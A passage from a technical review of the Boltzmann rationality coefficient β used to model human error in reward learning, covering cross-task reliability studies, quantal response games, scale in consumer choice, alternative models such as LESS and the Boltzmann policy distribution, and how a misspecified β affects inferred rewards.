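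People's relative noise levels were slightly more consistent across tasks than the absolute values. After controlling for age, the standardised coefficient for predicting a person's noise in one task from their noise in another was 0.28 for butterflies and boxes, 0.19 for butterflies and buttons, and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, for boxes and buttons. Eckstein and colleagues repeated the analysis on simulated people who used identical parameters in every task. The correlations for real people were significantly lower in two of the three pairs, so estimation error can't fully explain the weak correlations. Some of the consistency may reflect general engagement, since noisier participants also tended to respond slowly and miss trials.

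Pike and colleagues found much the same in adults. Among the parameters that act like β, the strongest correlation between two tasks was 0.23 when they correlated the finished estimates, and 0.345 (0.258 to 0.432) when they estimated the correlation inside a joint model. Even at the higher figure, one task's parameter accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other's. β was still more consistent across tasks than the learning rate, which showed no reliable correlation between them.

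Parameter estimates also differ greatly between experiments. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, a meta-analysis, found that every parameter's value depended consistently on the study it came from. A default β calculated by averaging published coefficients would therefore mostly be an average over experimental designs.

### Precision in games

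Game theorists use the Boltzmann formula for choices whose payoffs depend on what other people do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume that each player is more likely to choose actions with higher expected payoffs and expects the other players to do the same. In the logit version of their model, each player follows the Boltzmann formula with a precision λ, which is the same parameter as β. In equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities follow from the formula, given the other players' probabilities. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

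Take a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The row player wins 4 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. The column player wins 1 whenever the choices differ. If p and q are the row and column players' probabilities of choosing heads, the logit equilibrium satisfies

p = σ(λ · (5q − 1)) and q = σ(λ · (1 − 2p)), where σ is the logistic function used in BoRaEM

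At λ = 1, the row player chooses heads 72% of the time and the column player 39%. At λ = 3, the figures are 68% and 25%, and in the Nash equilibrium they are 50% and 20%. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ from several experimental datasets by maximum likelihood, which finds the value whose equilibrium best matches the observed choices.

Comparing λ between games requires a common unit of payoff, and even payoffs in dollars can be ambiguous. Schaaf and colleagues simulated their bandit task with an average β of 5.25 per dollar shown on the screen. But participants received only 5 cents for each of those dollars, so the same behaviour gives a β of 105 per dollar of actual pay. The right unit depends on whether people respond to the number on the screen or to the money they receive. Similarly, if an experimenter raises all the stakes tenfold and people play exactly as before, the fitted λ per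 dollar falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

Attitudes to risk can also distort estimates of β. Suppose that 70% of the time, someone chooses a certain $4 over an even chance of $10 or nothing. If reward equals money, the gamble is worth $1 more, and the fitted β is −0.85. If reward is instead the square root of the money, the certain $4 is worth 0.42 more than the gamble, and β is about 2.0. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, added risk aversion to the quantal response model for games like the one above. The combined model fit the data very well, and its estimates of risk aversion were stable across games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices. This suggests that some apparent errors in money games come from the analyst's assumption that each dollar is equally valuable. The same problem arises when experimenters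 assign a calibration reward in points and participants don't value points in proportion to their number.

The logit curve is also an assumption. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general quantal response model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any such game, even under strong restrictions on the random errors. A good fit is therefore evidence about people only to the extent that the data could have contradicted further assumptions, such as a logit curve with a single λ for several games.

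### Scale and taste in consumer choice

Economists who study consumers usually describe an option by its attributes, such as the speed, comfort and price of a train journey, and fit a weight for each. The reward is the weighted sum of the attributes, and the Boltzmann formula turns it into choice probabilities. Economists call β the scale. They usually set it to 1 because the choice probabilities depend only on β times the weights, so each fitted weight is an estimate of the true weight multiplied by the true β.

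Fitted weights combine people's tastes with their β, which causes trouble when researchers compare groups. Suppose the fitted weights on speed, comfort and price are 1, 0.5 and −0.8 for commuters, and 2, 1 and −1.6 for tourists. The tourists might care twice as much about all three, or they might have the same tastes and choose more consistently. The ratios between the weights are identical, so a single set of tastes describes both groups if the tourists' β is twice the commuters'. The same reasoning allowed researchers to compare crowdworkers who share a reward.

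Swait and Louviere proposed a test for such cases in 1993. The researcher first fits the two groups separately, which takes six weights, and then together, with three shared weights and one ratio of scales. If the log-likelihood drops by more than about 3, the researcher can reject shared tastes at the 5% level. If it doesn't, the ratio of scales estimates how much more consistent one group is than the other, provided both groups care equally strongly about the journey.

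The dispute becomes harder to resolve when every consumer has their own weights. The standard approach, mixed logit, draws each person's weights from a multivariate normal distribution. Critics argued that much of the variation is pure scale, with all of a person's weights rising or falling together because some people choose more randomly than others. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model with both kinds of variation and compares it on ten data sets with models that allow only one.

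If a model with a scale term fit better, that would show that people's weights tend to rise and fall together, but not why. Suppose three people have weights on speed and comfort of (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (3, 1.5). A model with one set of tastes and three levels of β fits these weights perfectly, and so does a model in which β is constant and people who care more about speed also care more about comfort. The researcher can only choose between the two models by assuming how tastes and β vary across the population.

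The distinction makes no difference when predicting one person's choices, but it matters when a system adds up the rewards of several people. A person arguably deserves more weight for caring three times as much about the outcome, but not for merely choosing more consistently.

Converting everything into money solves only part of this problem. Dividing the speed weight by the price weight cancels β and shows that tourists and commuters would both pay 1.25 units of money for one unit of speed. But β measured per dollar equals the size of the price weight, which also depends on how much a dollar matters to the person. A rich passenger who barely notices a $5 difference in fares would therefore have a low β and appear careless.

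### From money and bandits to demonstrations and ratings

The β values from these experiments cannot serve as defaults for a robot or a language model. They depend on the reward units, which are coins, points or dollars, and in learning tasks they also depend on the learning rate. A low β in a bandit task may also partly reflect exploration, and someone demonstrating a familiar chore has no reason to explore.

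The lottery and delayed-reward tasks are the most similar to the comparisons used in reward learning, because people see both options in full and have nothing to learn about them. Their high reliability is some reason to expect a person's β for comparisons to be fairly stable, though the fitting method contributed to that reliability. The experiments also showed people the exact sums, whereas a person's estimate of what a robot movement or a long answer is worth may change from day to day.

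None of these studies involved steering a robot or pushing its arm, where errors also come from motor control and the interface. All the tasks were simple choices on a screen, yet performance on one was only weakly correlated with performance on another. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to calibrate β on comparisons and use it for demonstrations. The effect of practice seems more likely to carry over to demonstrations, because people who demonstrate a task repeatedly should also become more consistent at it.

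A β estimated from bandit or lottery choices can't predict ratings without an additional model of how each person uses the scale, because someone who gives an answer 7 out of 10 isn't choosing between two options with different rewards. Two people with the same β for choices might disagree by two points on every answer because one never gives more than an 8.

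## Whether one number describes human error

Maximum likelihood will fit a β to almost any set of choices, whether or not the person's errors resemble Boltzmann noise. But at every value of β, the Boltzmann model assumes that the relative odds of two options depend only on their own rewards, not on what else is available. It also assumes that someone's past mistakes don't help predict their next one, once the observer knows the reward and the current situation. Researchers have tested both assumptions on people.

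### Similar options

Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or the right, and both paths are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each path a probability of 50%. If we add two equally good paths on the right, almost identical to the one already there, each of the four paths gets 25%, so the probability of going left halves. Because the rewards are equal, this prediction is the same for every β.

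Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a model that avoids this. (This is a separate paper from the one on physical corrections.) With β included, their formula for the probability of a trajectory ξ is

p(ξ) ∝ exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), with the sum running over every available trajectory ξ′

The similarity s(ξ, ξ′) is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features move apart. The denominator is therefore larger when more trajectories have features close to those of ξ. Three identical trajectories each get a third of the usual weight and together count as one option. If no two trajectories are alike, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann model.

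To test the two models, the researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. They were meant to prefer short paths that avoided the obstacle, but they might also have preferred one side. To check for this, a control group of 40 first chose between two good paths, one on each side, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns.

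| Share choosing the left path, with three paths on the right | |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| Observed | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). However, the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction from about 0.01 to about 0.08. The data still fit LESS better, but the result needs a larger replication. LESS wasn't a perfect fit, since it predicts that people who went right would spread evenly over the three paths, and they tended to favour one.

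If people do group similar options, the fitted β will depend on how many near-copies the choice set contains. Say someone treats three near-identical paths as a single option, and has a β of 2 when choosing between that option and a different path. If the different path is better by 1, they pick it 88% of the time. A Boltzmann model that counts four separate paths fits this choice rate only with a β of 3.1. If the three similar paths are better by 1 instead, the person picks one of them 88% of the time, and the fitted β is 0.9, even though they are just as reliable as before.

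This matters most for demonstrations and corrections, where people choose from a continuous range of movements, many of them nearly the same. A robot can't list them all, so it usually draws a sample. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, then repeated the reward inference with ten different samples of alternative trajectories. When the robot learned to avoid a laptop from a single demonstration, its conclusions varied less between samples under LESS than under the Boltzmann model, as long as each sample had 100 trajectories or fewer. With 300 or more, the two models were equally consistent.

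When the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations at once, the Boltzmann model was the more consistent of the two. The researchers attribute this to demonstrations with unusual features, which dominate Boltzmann inference because they have few similar alternatives. They note that it isn't clear which model was more accurate, since nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

### Repeated mistakes

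Suppose someone walks to work each day by route A or route B, B is better by 1, and the observer assumes β = 5. Because the model treats mistakes as independent, it predicts B with a probability of 99% each day, even after the person has taken A four days in a row. Refitting β doesn't help much, because the best nonnegative value is 0, which gives each route a probability of 50% even though the person has taken A every day.

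Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single trajectories. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. The chance that a person follows policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward the policy is expected to earn, with later rewards discounted. The observer starts with these probabilities and updates them after each action. If the only possible policies for the walker were "always A" and "always B", a single day would reveal which one they follow. The full model also includes policies that mix the routes. A second parameter, α, sets how common these are before any reward comes into play, so that a low α describes people who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. β and α thus separate how good a person's habits are from how regular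 they are.

The researchers tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game's score served as the known reward. At each step, a program predicted a player's next action from that player's earlier actions in the session, which lasted about three minutes. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model was no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a neural network trained on other people's games. A low α predicted people better than a higher one.

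This comparison puts the Boltzmann model at a disadvantage because Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the human data. They chose 10 because it was the noisiest setting that kept simulated players' scores from falling to nearly zero. A model with a fitted β would have done no worse than random guessing, which corresponds to β = 0, and might have done better.

Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing for that step. The game ran at six or seven steps a second, so many of these steps were probably gaps between keystrokes rather than decisions to stand still. When the researchers excluded the "stay" actions, the Boltzmann model's predictions improved, but the policy model and the neural network still did better. Part of the Boltzmann model's original failure therefore came from treating every time step as a choice. The same problem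 could affect any β fitted to data from real-time controls, including the demonstrations in Ghosal and colleagues' user study.

The policy model's remaining advantage is consistent with people repeating their mistakes. For each layout, Laidlaw and Dragan show a situation that one player faced several times and handled in the same inefficient way. The policy model adapted, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different action. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

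Repetition also affects the standard error of β. If someone takes the same wrong turn ten times out of habit, a Boltzmann fit treats these as ten independent errors when there may be only one to explain, so the standard error will be too small.

### Letting β depend on the situation

A less drastic change is to keep the Boltzmann formula but let β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this for each comparison. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, does it for each state, on the grounds that people find some situations noisier or less familiar than others:

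P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) · r(s)), with the sum running over the states s in the trajectory

Both β(s) and r(s) are weighted sums of features of the state, and the algorithm learns the two sets of weights. Even a single β is hard to identify because it is multiplied by the reward, and here each state has its own product of the two. Lerner acknowledges that one person's demonstrations can't separate β from reward, and proposes pooling demonstrations from several people who share a reward but have their own β weights.

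Even pooling can't separate reward from β if the features are too flexible. With a separate feature for each state, we could double the reward of one state and halve everyone's β there without changing the probability of any trajectory. The method needs a small set of features, which limits how reward and β can vary.

The formula also represents unreliability oddly. If someone steers badly on a narrow bridge, a low β there reduces the weight of the reward collected on the bridge, as if the person cared less about being on it. To represent noisier steering, the formula would have to multiply the long-run values of the actions available on the bridge by β(s), as the step-by-step formula for demonstrations does.

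Lerner's model has no support from human data so far. In a small simulated grid, the method recovered the weights that had generated the trajectories. Lerner planned to fit the model to *Overcooked* recordings from 88 people and compare its predictions with those of an ordinary Boltzmann model and the policy model, but reports not having run these experiments.

### Mistakes caused by forgetting

Some errors look random only because the observer doesn't know what the person believes. Someone who has misplaced their phone may search several unlikely places. Fitting a model that assumes they know where the phone is would produce a low β, even if each search makes sense given what they remember.

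Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model the memory itself. Their simulated person sees things, gradually forgets or misremembers them, works out what is probably true from what remains, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula. A parameter θ sets how good the memory is. To estimate θ, the algorithm simulates many people with different values of θ and different possible memories. After each real action, it gives more weight to the simulated people who were likely to have taken that action.

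The researchers tested this in a T-shaped maze, where the simulated person has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching arm of the T. The algorithm recovered θ from fewer than 100 steps. It also helped a simulated assistant decide whether to tell the person where to go or just remind them of what they had seen. The assistant could not have made that decision from a low β, because a forgetful person and a clumsy one would have much the same value.

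No people took part, and the observer has to know in advance how memories decay, except for the value of θ. The model still uses β for any randomness that forgetting doesn't explain. This leaves less for β to account for, but it requires assuming much more about how the person thinks.

### The case for one fitted number

Reward inference can succeed even when the Boltzmann model predicts behaviour poorly, because it only requires the choices to be more probable under the true reward than under the alternatives. If a player's pauses in *Overcooked* are about equally improbable under every candidate reward, they make the predictions worse without changing which reward fits best. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far when they argue from the *Overcooked* results that if the model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour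 alone.

Ghosal and colleagues put this to the test with simulated people whose biases they controlled. Each bias changes how the person calculates long-run value:

- A myopic person discounts later rewards too heavily.
- A person with extremal bias cares mostly about the highest reward along a path and neglects the rest.
- An optimist overestimates the chance that an uncertain move will turn out well, and a pessimist underestimates it.

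The simulated person then chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to the biased values. No β makes the formula describe these choices exactly when it uses the true values. The researchers inferred the person's reward from demonstrations in three ways: with the default β of 1, with a β fitted on other rewards, and with full knowledge of the bias.

Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias. For a person with both at moderate strength, normalised regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) with the default, 0.11 (0.08) with the fitted β and 0.05 (0.10) with the true bias model. The fitted β thus achieved about four fifths of the true model's improvement over the default. The standard errors are too large to establish whether the fitted β was really worse than the true model in this case. For single biases, the gap between the fitted β and the true model was often large.

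The default of 1 did badly even though the simulation used β = 1. A fitted β reflects both the randomness in a person's choices and the value they lose through bias, so it usually differs from the β that generated them. Fitting β probably helped here mainly by making the robot more cautious. For myopic demonstrations, lowering the default to 0.5 brought performance closer to that of the fitted value, and raising it to 5 made performance worse. A well-chosen low constant might therefore have brought much of the same benefit without calibration.

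The advantage of fitting β was less consistent for other kinds of feedback. It was substantial for comparisons by myopic people, but over a narrower range of discount factors. For e-stops, it was slight and not significant.

### Why fitting fails for optimists

For optimism and pessimism, the fitted β did no better than the default, and regret rose with the strength of the bias. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the β that maximum likelihood would return with unlimited demonstrations, separately for each candidate reward. The values were nearly the same across rewards for myopia but varied much more for optimism, so for optimism a β fitted on the calibration rewards could be wrong for the reward the robot was trying to infer.

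For example, suppose two paths each give a reward after three steps, and a myopic person halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. They perceive the difference between the paths as one eighth of its true size. If they choose with β = 1, the fitted β is 0.125, whatever the two rewards are. In a grid, rewards arrive at many different times, so the match is only approximate.

Take an optimist, also with β = 1, who chooses between a safe 0.5 and a gamble that pays off half the time. The optimist believes it pays off 90% of the time. If the prize is 2, the gamble is really better by 0.5, but the optimist thinks it is better by 1.3 and picks it 79% of the time, so the fitted β is 2.6. If the prize is 0.8, the gamble is really worse by 0.1, but the optimist thinks it is better by 0.22, so the fitted β is −2.2. The optimism is the same in both cases, but it favours the better option in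 the first and the worse option in the second.

A stable β is not enough for reward inference. The researchers also compared the biased person's behaviour with what Boltzmann choosers would do under many other rewards. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The robot can tell the rewards apart only if the divergences are spread out, meaning that some rewards explain the behaviour much better than others.

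| Bias | Effect of fitting β | Fitted β across rewards | Overlap between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Lower regret, but worse than the true model when severe | Nearly constant | Severe myopia: all rewards fit about equally well |
| Extremal | Lower regret, and close to the true model at some strengths | Nearly constant | Little overlap where fitting works, heavy overlap where it fails |
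| Optimism or pessimism | No improvement | More variable | Extreme bias: all rewards fit about equally badly |

A myopic person with a discount factor of 0.1 is almost indifferent to anything beyond the next step. A Boltzmann model can match this behaviour well, with a β that barely changes between rewards, but the reward is still hard to infer because many rewards match the behaviour equally well. This is likely because the fitted β is very low, so every reward predicts nearly random movement. The results for extremal bias also show that this overlap between rewards matters more than the stability of β, since β was most stable at some of the bias strengths where fitting worked worst.

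An experimenter can check whether β is stable in real people by assigning several calibration rewards and fitting β to each separately. Ghosal and colleagues' seven participants each worked with five rewards, so their data could have been used for a rough version of this check. Overlap is harder to measure because it requires a good estimate of how often the person takes each action in each state.

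### Assuming the wrong kind of error

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also used simulations but were much more pessimistic about the Boltzmann assumption. They modeled a wider range of biases, including exaggerated sensitivity to losses and an illusion of control over chance events. They placed the simulated people in 20 small, randomly generated environments with 64 possible rewards. They then measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot assigns to the true reward after watching the person.

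When the robot assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10, its log loss was sometimes higher than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior. If all 64 rewards start equally likely, the prior has a log loss of 4.16. A robot that becomes confident in the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9.

In one of their examples, a grid has a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. A myopic person heads for the small one because they don't plan enough steps ahead to consider the larger one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to the person than the small one.

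These results don't contradict those of Ghosal and colleagues, because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 instead of fitting it. A high β makes the robot confident, and log loss penalises confident errors heavily. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing and keeps its prior, so some β always does at least as well as the prior. Maximum likelihood might not yield such a β, but it would probably have given a value well below 10 for the more biased people. The study is therefore strong evidence against a high default β but weaker evidence against a fitted one.

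Its other main finding is harder to account for with a fitted β. When the robot knew the type and strength of the bias, some biased people revealed more about their reward than perfectly rational ones. In a driving simulation, a car merged into traffic under one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them, and from this the robot learned about half of what there was to know about the reward. A Boltzmann model with a low β would treat the overtaking as noise and lose much of that information.

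Random errors can be informative if they follow the Boltzmann curve. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, so their choices reveal only which one is better. Someone with a known, finite β picks the worse option more often when the reward gap is small, so their error rate can also be used to estimate the size of the gap. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the assumed curve and the assumed β.

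An inexact model of the bias can still help the robot. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, the robot did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when its model had the type of bias right but the strength wrong. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of myopia, treating a person who planned only a few steps ahead as one who discounted the future too heavily. These tests again used β = 10 for the Boltzmann model, so they don't show whether a roughly correct bias model would beat a fitted β.

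## What a wrong fixed value does to the inferred reward

A wrong β sometimes does no harm. Suppose someone with a β of 0.5 repeatedly chooses between the same two options, and one is better by 2. They pick the better one 73% of the time, so the log-odds of picking it are 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1, and a learner that assumes β = 5 infers a gap of 0.2. Both get the size wrong but correctly identify the preferred option. With more options, every inferred gap is off by the same factor, so the ranking and the best policy stay the same.

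A wrong fixed β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, provided there is a single kind of feedback with a single β and the learner's rewards can take any size. This holds even for a small dataset, because the likelihood depends only on β times the reward. For the same reason, β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, as Kaufmann and colleagues note.

### Skalse and Abate's theorem

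Skalse and Abate (2022) prove a version of this for multi-step tasks in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their framework, which assumes unlimited data, the person's true reward produces some behaviour, and the learner finds a reward that would produce the same behaviour under its own model of the person. The learner's model is robust to a particular error if the inferred reward always ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

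The Boltzmann model is provably robust to any wrong positive β, and to no other error, in the sense that the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. If the learner assumes β̂ instead of the true β, the true reward multiplied by β/β̂ gives the same action probabilities. Other rewards also do, but they differ from this one only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. Neither change affects the ranking of policies.

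The true β can even depend on the reward function. Someone might choose more carefully about medicine than about films, and a learner with one fixed β would still rank policies correctly for each. The theorem doesn't cover a β that varies between states within a task, but a weaker result by Skalse and Abate does. If the best action in every state is also the person's most likely action, the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, although it may rank the others wrongly. This covers a person who steers badly on a narrow bridge, if the best move is still their most common one.

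Assuming the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the world is more serious than assuming a wrong β, because the standard models then no longer guarantee even that the inferred reward leads to the right optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether the inferred reward is still close to the true one when the discount factor is only slightly wrong. It also notes that the Boltzmann model is robust to "arbitrary misspecification" of β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the theorem about β in a longer treatment.

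The theorem uses long-run values that assume the agent acts optimally from the next step on. Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for models with an entropy bonus, where a wrong weight on the bonus is harmless. Neither theorem covers the "soft" values used by Ghosal and colleagues, because those values keep the weight at 1 while β varies. With those values, a wrong β can do more than rescale the reward.

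### Limits on the size of the reward

A learner that normalises its rewards can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling them. If the true reward vector has length 1 and the true β is 1, a learner that assumes β = 5 would need a vector of length 0.2, which the normalisation rules out. Skalse and Abate extend their theorem to restricted sets of rewards, but only if some reward in the set can still explain the behaviour.

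Suppose a person choosing between train journeys has β = 1 and gives speed a weight of 0.8 and comfort a weight of 0.6, so the weight vector has length 1. Half the questions offer one extra unit of speed, and the other half one extra unit of comfort. The person takes the extra speed 69% of the time and the extra comfort 65% of the time. The table shows the weight vector of length 1 that best fits unlimited answers.

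| Assumed β | Inferred weight on speed | Inferred weight on comfort | Speed weight divided by comfort weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| 1 (true) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 5.9 |

At β = 5, the true weights predict that the person takes the extra speed 98% of the time and the extra comfort 95% of the time. Both predictions are far too high, but the learner can't shrink both weights at once. The best compromise is to shrink the weight on comfort until that prediction is nearly right, which leaves a bad prediction for speed. The learner would then choose one extra unit of speed over two of comfort, although the person prefers the comfort.

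Assuming a β five times too low did almost no damage here, but only because the two kinds of question were equally common. If questions about speed were three times as common as questions about comfort, the learner with β = 0.2 would infer a weight on speed 3.3 times that on comfort, and would also choose wrongly between one unit of speed and two of comfort. The learner with β = 5 would do even worse, inferring that comfort matters about 5.5 times as much as speed.

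A prior on the reward is a softer limit on the inference. If the designer expects comfort to matter more than speed, a few answers can overturn that expectation when the assumed β is high, but it takes more when β is low. Averaging over candidate rewards also makes the result sensitive to β. Ghosal and colleagues' robot acts on the posterior mean, which weights each candidate reward by its probability. Changing β changes those probabilities, so it can change the mean even when the most probable reward stays the same.

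### Ghosal and colleagues' propositions

Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a low β when no accurate estimate is available, and support this with three propositions about how the robot interprets a single choice.

They begin with a person who always picks the best option, and claim that the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. This is false in general. Their proof relies on the chosen option having the highest true reward, but that doesn't show that the true reward makes the choice more probable than other rewards would. If the train passenger above never made mistakes, they would always take the extra unit, whether of speed or comfort. With equal numbers of both questions, the best-fitting vector of length 1 would be 0.71 for each feature, not the true 0.8 and 0.6. However, at any β, the true reward gives the choices of someone who never makes mistakes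 at least as much probability as random choice would, so these choices never rule it out.

The next claim is that the robot becomes more confident (its belief has lower entropy) as the assumed β rises, but the proof covers only the extremes. At β = 0, the choice has no effect on the belief. As β goes to infinity, the robot rules out every reward under which another option would have been better. Between these extremes, confidence can fall as well as rise. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely at first, and the option the person picked is better under both, by 0.1 under the first and by 10 under the second. After the choice, the robot gives the second reward a probability of 66% if β = 1, but only about 50% if β = 100, because both rewards then predict the choice almost perfectly. If a different option is better under each reward, confidence rises steadily with β.

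The last proposition concerns mistakes. If the person's choice is worse than the best option by some gap under the true reward, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β̂ · gap)

If the chosen option is worth 1 less than the best one, the probability of choosing it is at most 37% when the assumed β̂ is 1, 0.7% when it is 5 and 0.005% when it is 10. This upper bound falls steadily as β̂ increases, but the probability itself can rise first. Suppose the best of ten options is worth 1.1, the person picks one worth 1, and the other eight are worth nothing. The probability of that choice is 10% at β̂ = 0, 20% at β̂ = 1, 37% at β̂ = 5 and less than 1% at β̂ = 50. A slightly suboptimal choice is therefore only weak evidence against the true reward when β̂ is moderately high, while a much worse choice can nearly rule it out.

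The evidence that setting the value too low leads to less regret than setting it too high comes from simulations. The propositions can't prove this, because none of them involves regret.

### Simulations with the default, fitted and true values

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, with various true values of β, on the same kind of coloured grid as in their user study. The candidate rewards were 1,000 vectors of length 1. The robot received five demonstrations, five comparisons or five e-stops, and then acted on its posterior mean. The researchers compared a robot that used the default β of 1, one that had fitted β to 20 responses under calibration rewards, and one that was given the true value. They averaged the results over ten random rewards and two random seeds.

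When the simulated people were very noisy, the default β was too high, and the robot using it had significantly more regret than the robot using the fitted β. The fitted and true values gave almost the same results. When the true β was above 1, the default was too low, but all three robots had similar regret. This asymmetry is the main basis for the advice to err on the low side when choosing β.

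Regret measures only how well the robot acts. Ghosal and colleagues also calculated the squared distance between the inferred and true reward vectors. By this measure, the default did worse than the fitted value even when the default was too low. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward may differ from the true one by a constant, which can leave behaviour unchanged.

Shrinkage is another likely cause. Take the difference in tile counts between the chosen and rejected paths in each comparison, halve it, and call the sum over all comparisons D. If β̂ is small enough and the prior treats all directions alike, the posterior mean is approximately

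β̂ · D / 4

where 4 is the number of colours. Halving β̂ then halves the length of the inferred vector without changing its direction, so the robot behaves the same. But a vector with the right direction and a length of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. At β = 1, with paths that differ by several tiles, the approximation is rough, though the posterior mean is still shorter when the robot is less certain.

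The size of the reward matters whenever a system adds it to something measured in fixed units. Suppose a detour is worth 1 to a robot's owner but costs 1.5 in electricity. If the robot can infer rewards of any size and assumes half the true β, it will value the detour at 2 and take it. The same problem can arise in RLHF, where a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Doubling the inferred reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so rescaling the reward changes what the model learns.

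Assuming the true value of the coefficient does not necessarily minimise expected regret. Jeon and colleagues found this for the coefficient that describes how people choose which kind of feedback to give, when they varied the assumed value from 0 to 10 and averaged over 50 random rewards. One possible reason is that they averaged regret over the robot's whole belief, which can favour overconfidence. Suppose a robot accurately believes that one reward has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. If it acts on a reward drawn from that belief, it picks the right one 58% of the time, whereas an overconfident robot that always acts on the more likely reward picks the right one 70% of the time.

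### Sources of unequal reliability

Lowering a default β makes the robot more cautious about all the feedback it receives, but doesn't help it decide which feedback to trust. Suppose a robot is considering two rewards, equally likely at first. It sees a demonstration in which a person takes one of two routes, and an answer to a comparison.

- In the demonstration, the person takes the route that is worse by 2 under the right reward and better by 2 under the wrong one.
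- In the comparison, the person picks the option that is better by 1 under the right reward and worse by 1 under the wrong one.

The two rewards are mirror images, so the denominators in the choice formula cancel. The log-odds of the right reward are then β for comparisons minus twice β for demonstrations.

| Assumed β for demonstrations | Assumed β for comparisons | Probability of the right reward |
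|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 83% |

If the robot uses one β for both kinds of feedback, it always rates the wrong reward as more likely, and lowering β only makes it less confident. If the person's β is actually 2 for comparisons and 0.2 for the other kind of feedback, the robot should be fairly confident in the right reward.

More feedback would solve the problem in this example. Someone with those coefficients takes the better route 60% of the time and picks the better option in the comparison 88% of the time, so even a robot that assumes β = 1 for both would eventually favour the right reward. More feedback wouldn't solve it if each kind of feedback were informative about a different feature. Suppose the person cares equally about speed and comfort, but the demonstrations differ only in speed and the comparisons only in comfort. With unlimited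 data, a robot that assumes β = 1 for both infers a weight of 0.2 on speed and 2 on comfort, so it concludes that comfort matters ten times as much. Assuming a different β, but still the same one for both, wouldn't change that ratio.

Giving demonstrators different coefficients doesn't correct the inferred reward if their errors consistently go in one direction. In Kim and colleagues' proof, one demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions, and several others always take the worse one. The learner assigns each demonstrator a positive β in advance and fits one shared reward, with the two actions' rewards adding up to 1. If every β is 1, two bad demonstrators are enough to make the learner rate the worse action at least 0.5 higher. Lowering β to 0.1 for the bad demonstrators raises the number needed to 13. The error remains possible because, with any positive β, the learner still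 treats their choices as evidence for the worse action.

Kim and colleagues also ran a test on a grid with 20 shortcuts, using β = 1 for everyone. The demonstrators knew different numbers of shortcuts, from one to all 20, and ignored the rest. The error was how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the best possible under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the Boltzmann-based method fell from 0.594 to 0.330, while that of their own method fell from 0.428 to 0.002. The test doesn't show how much of the Boltzmann-based method's remaining error came from giving everyone the same β, because the researchers didn't try fitted values and the demonstrators' mistakes were systematic.

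### Small errors in the model of the person

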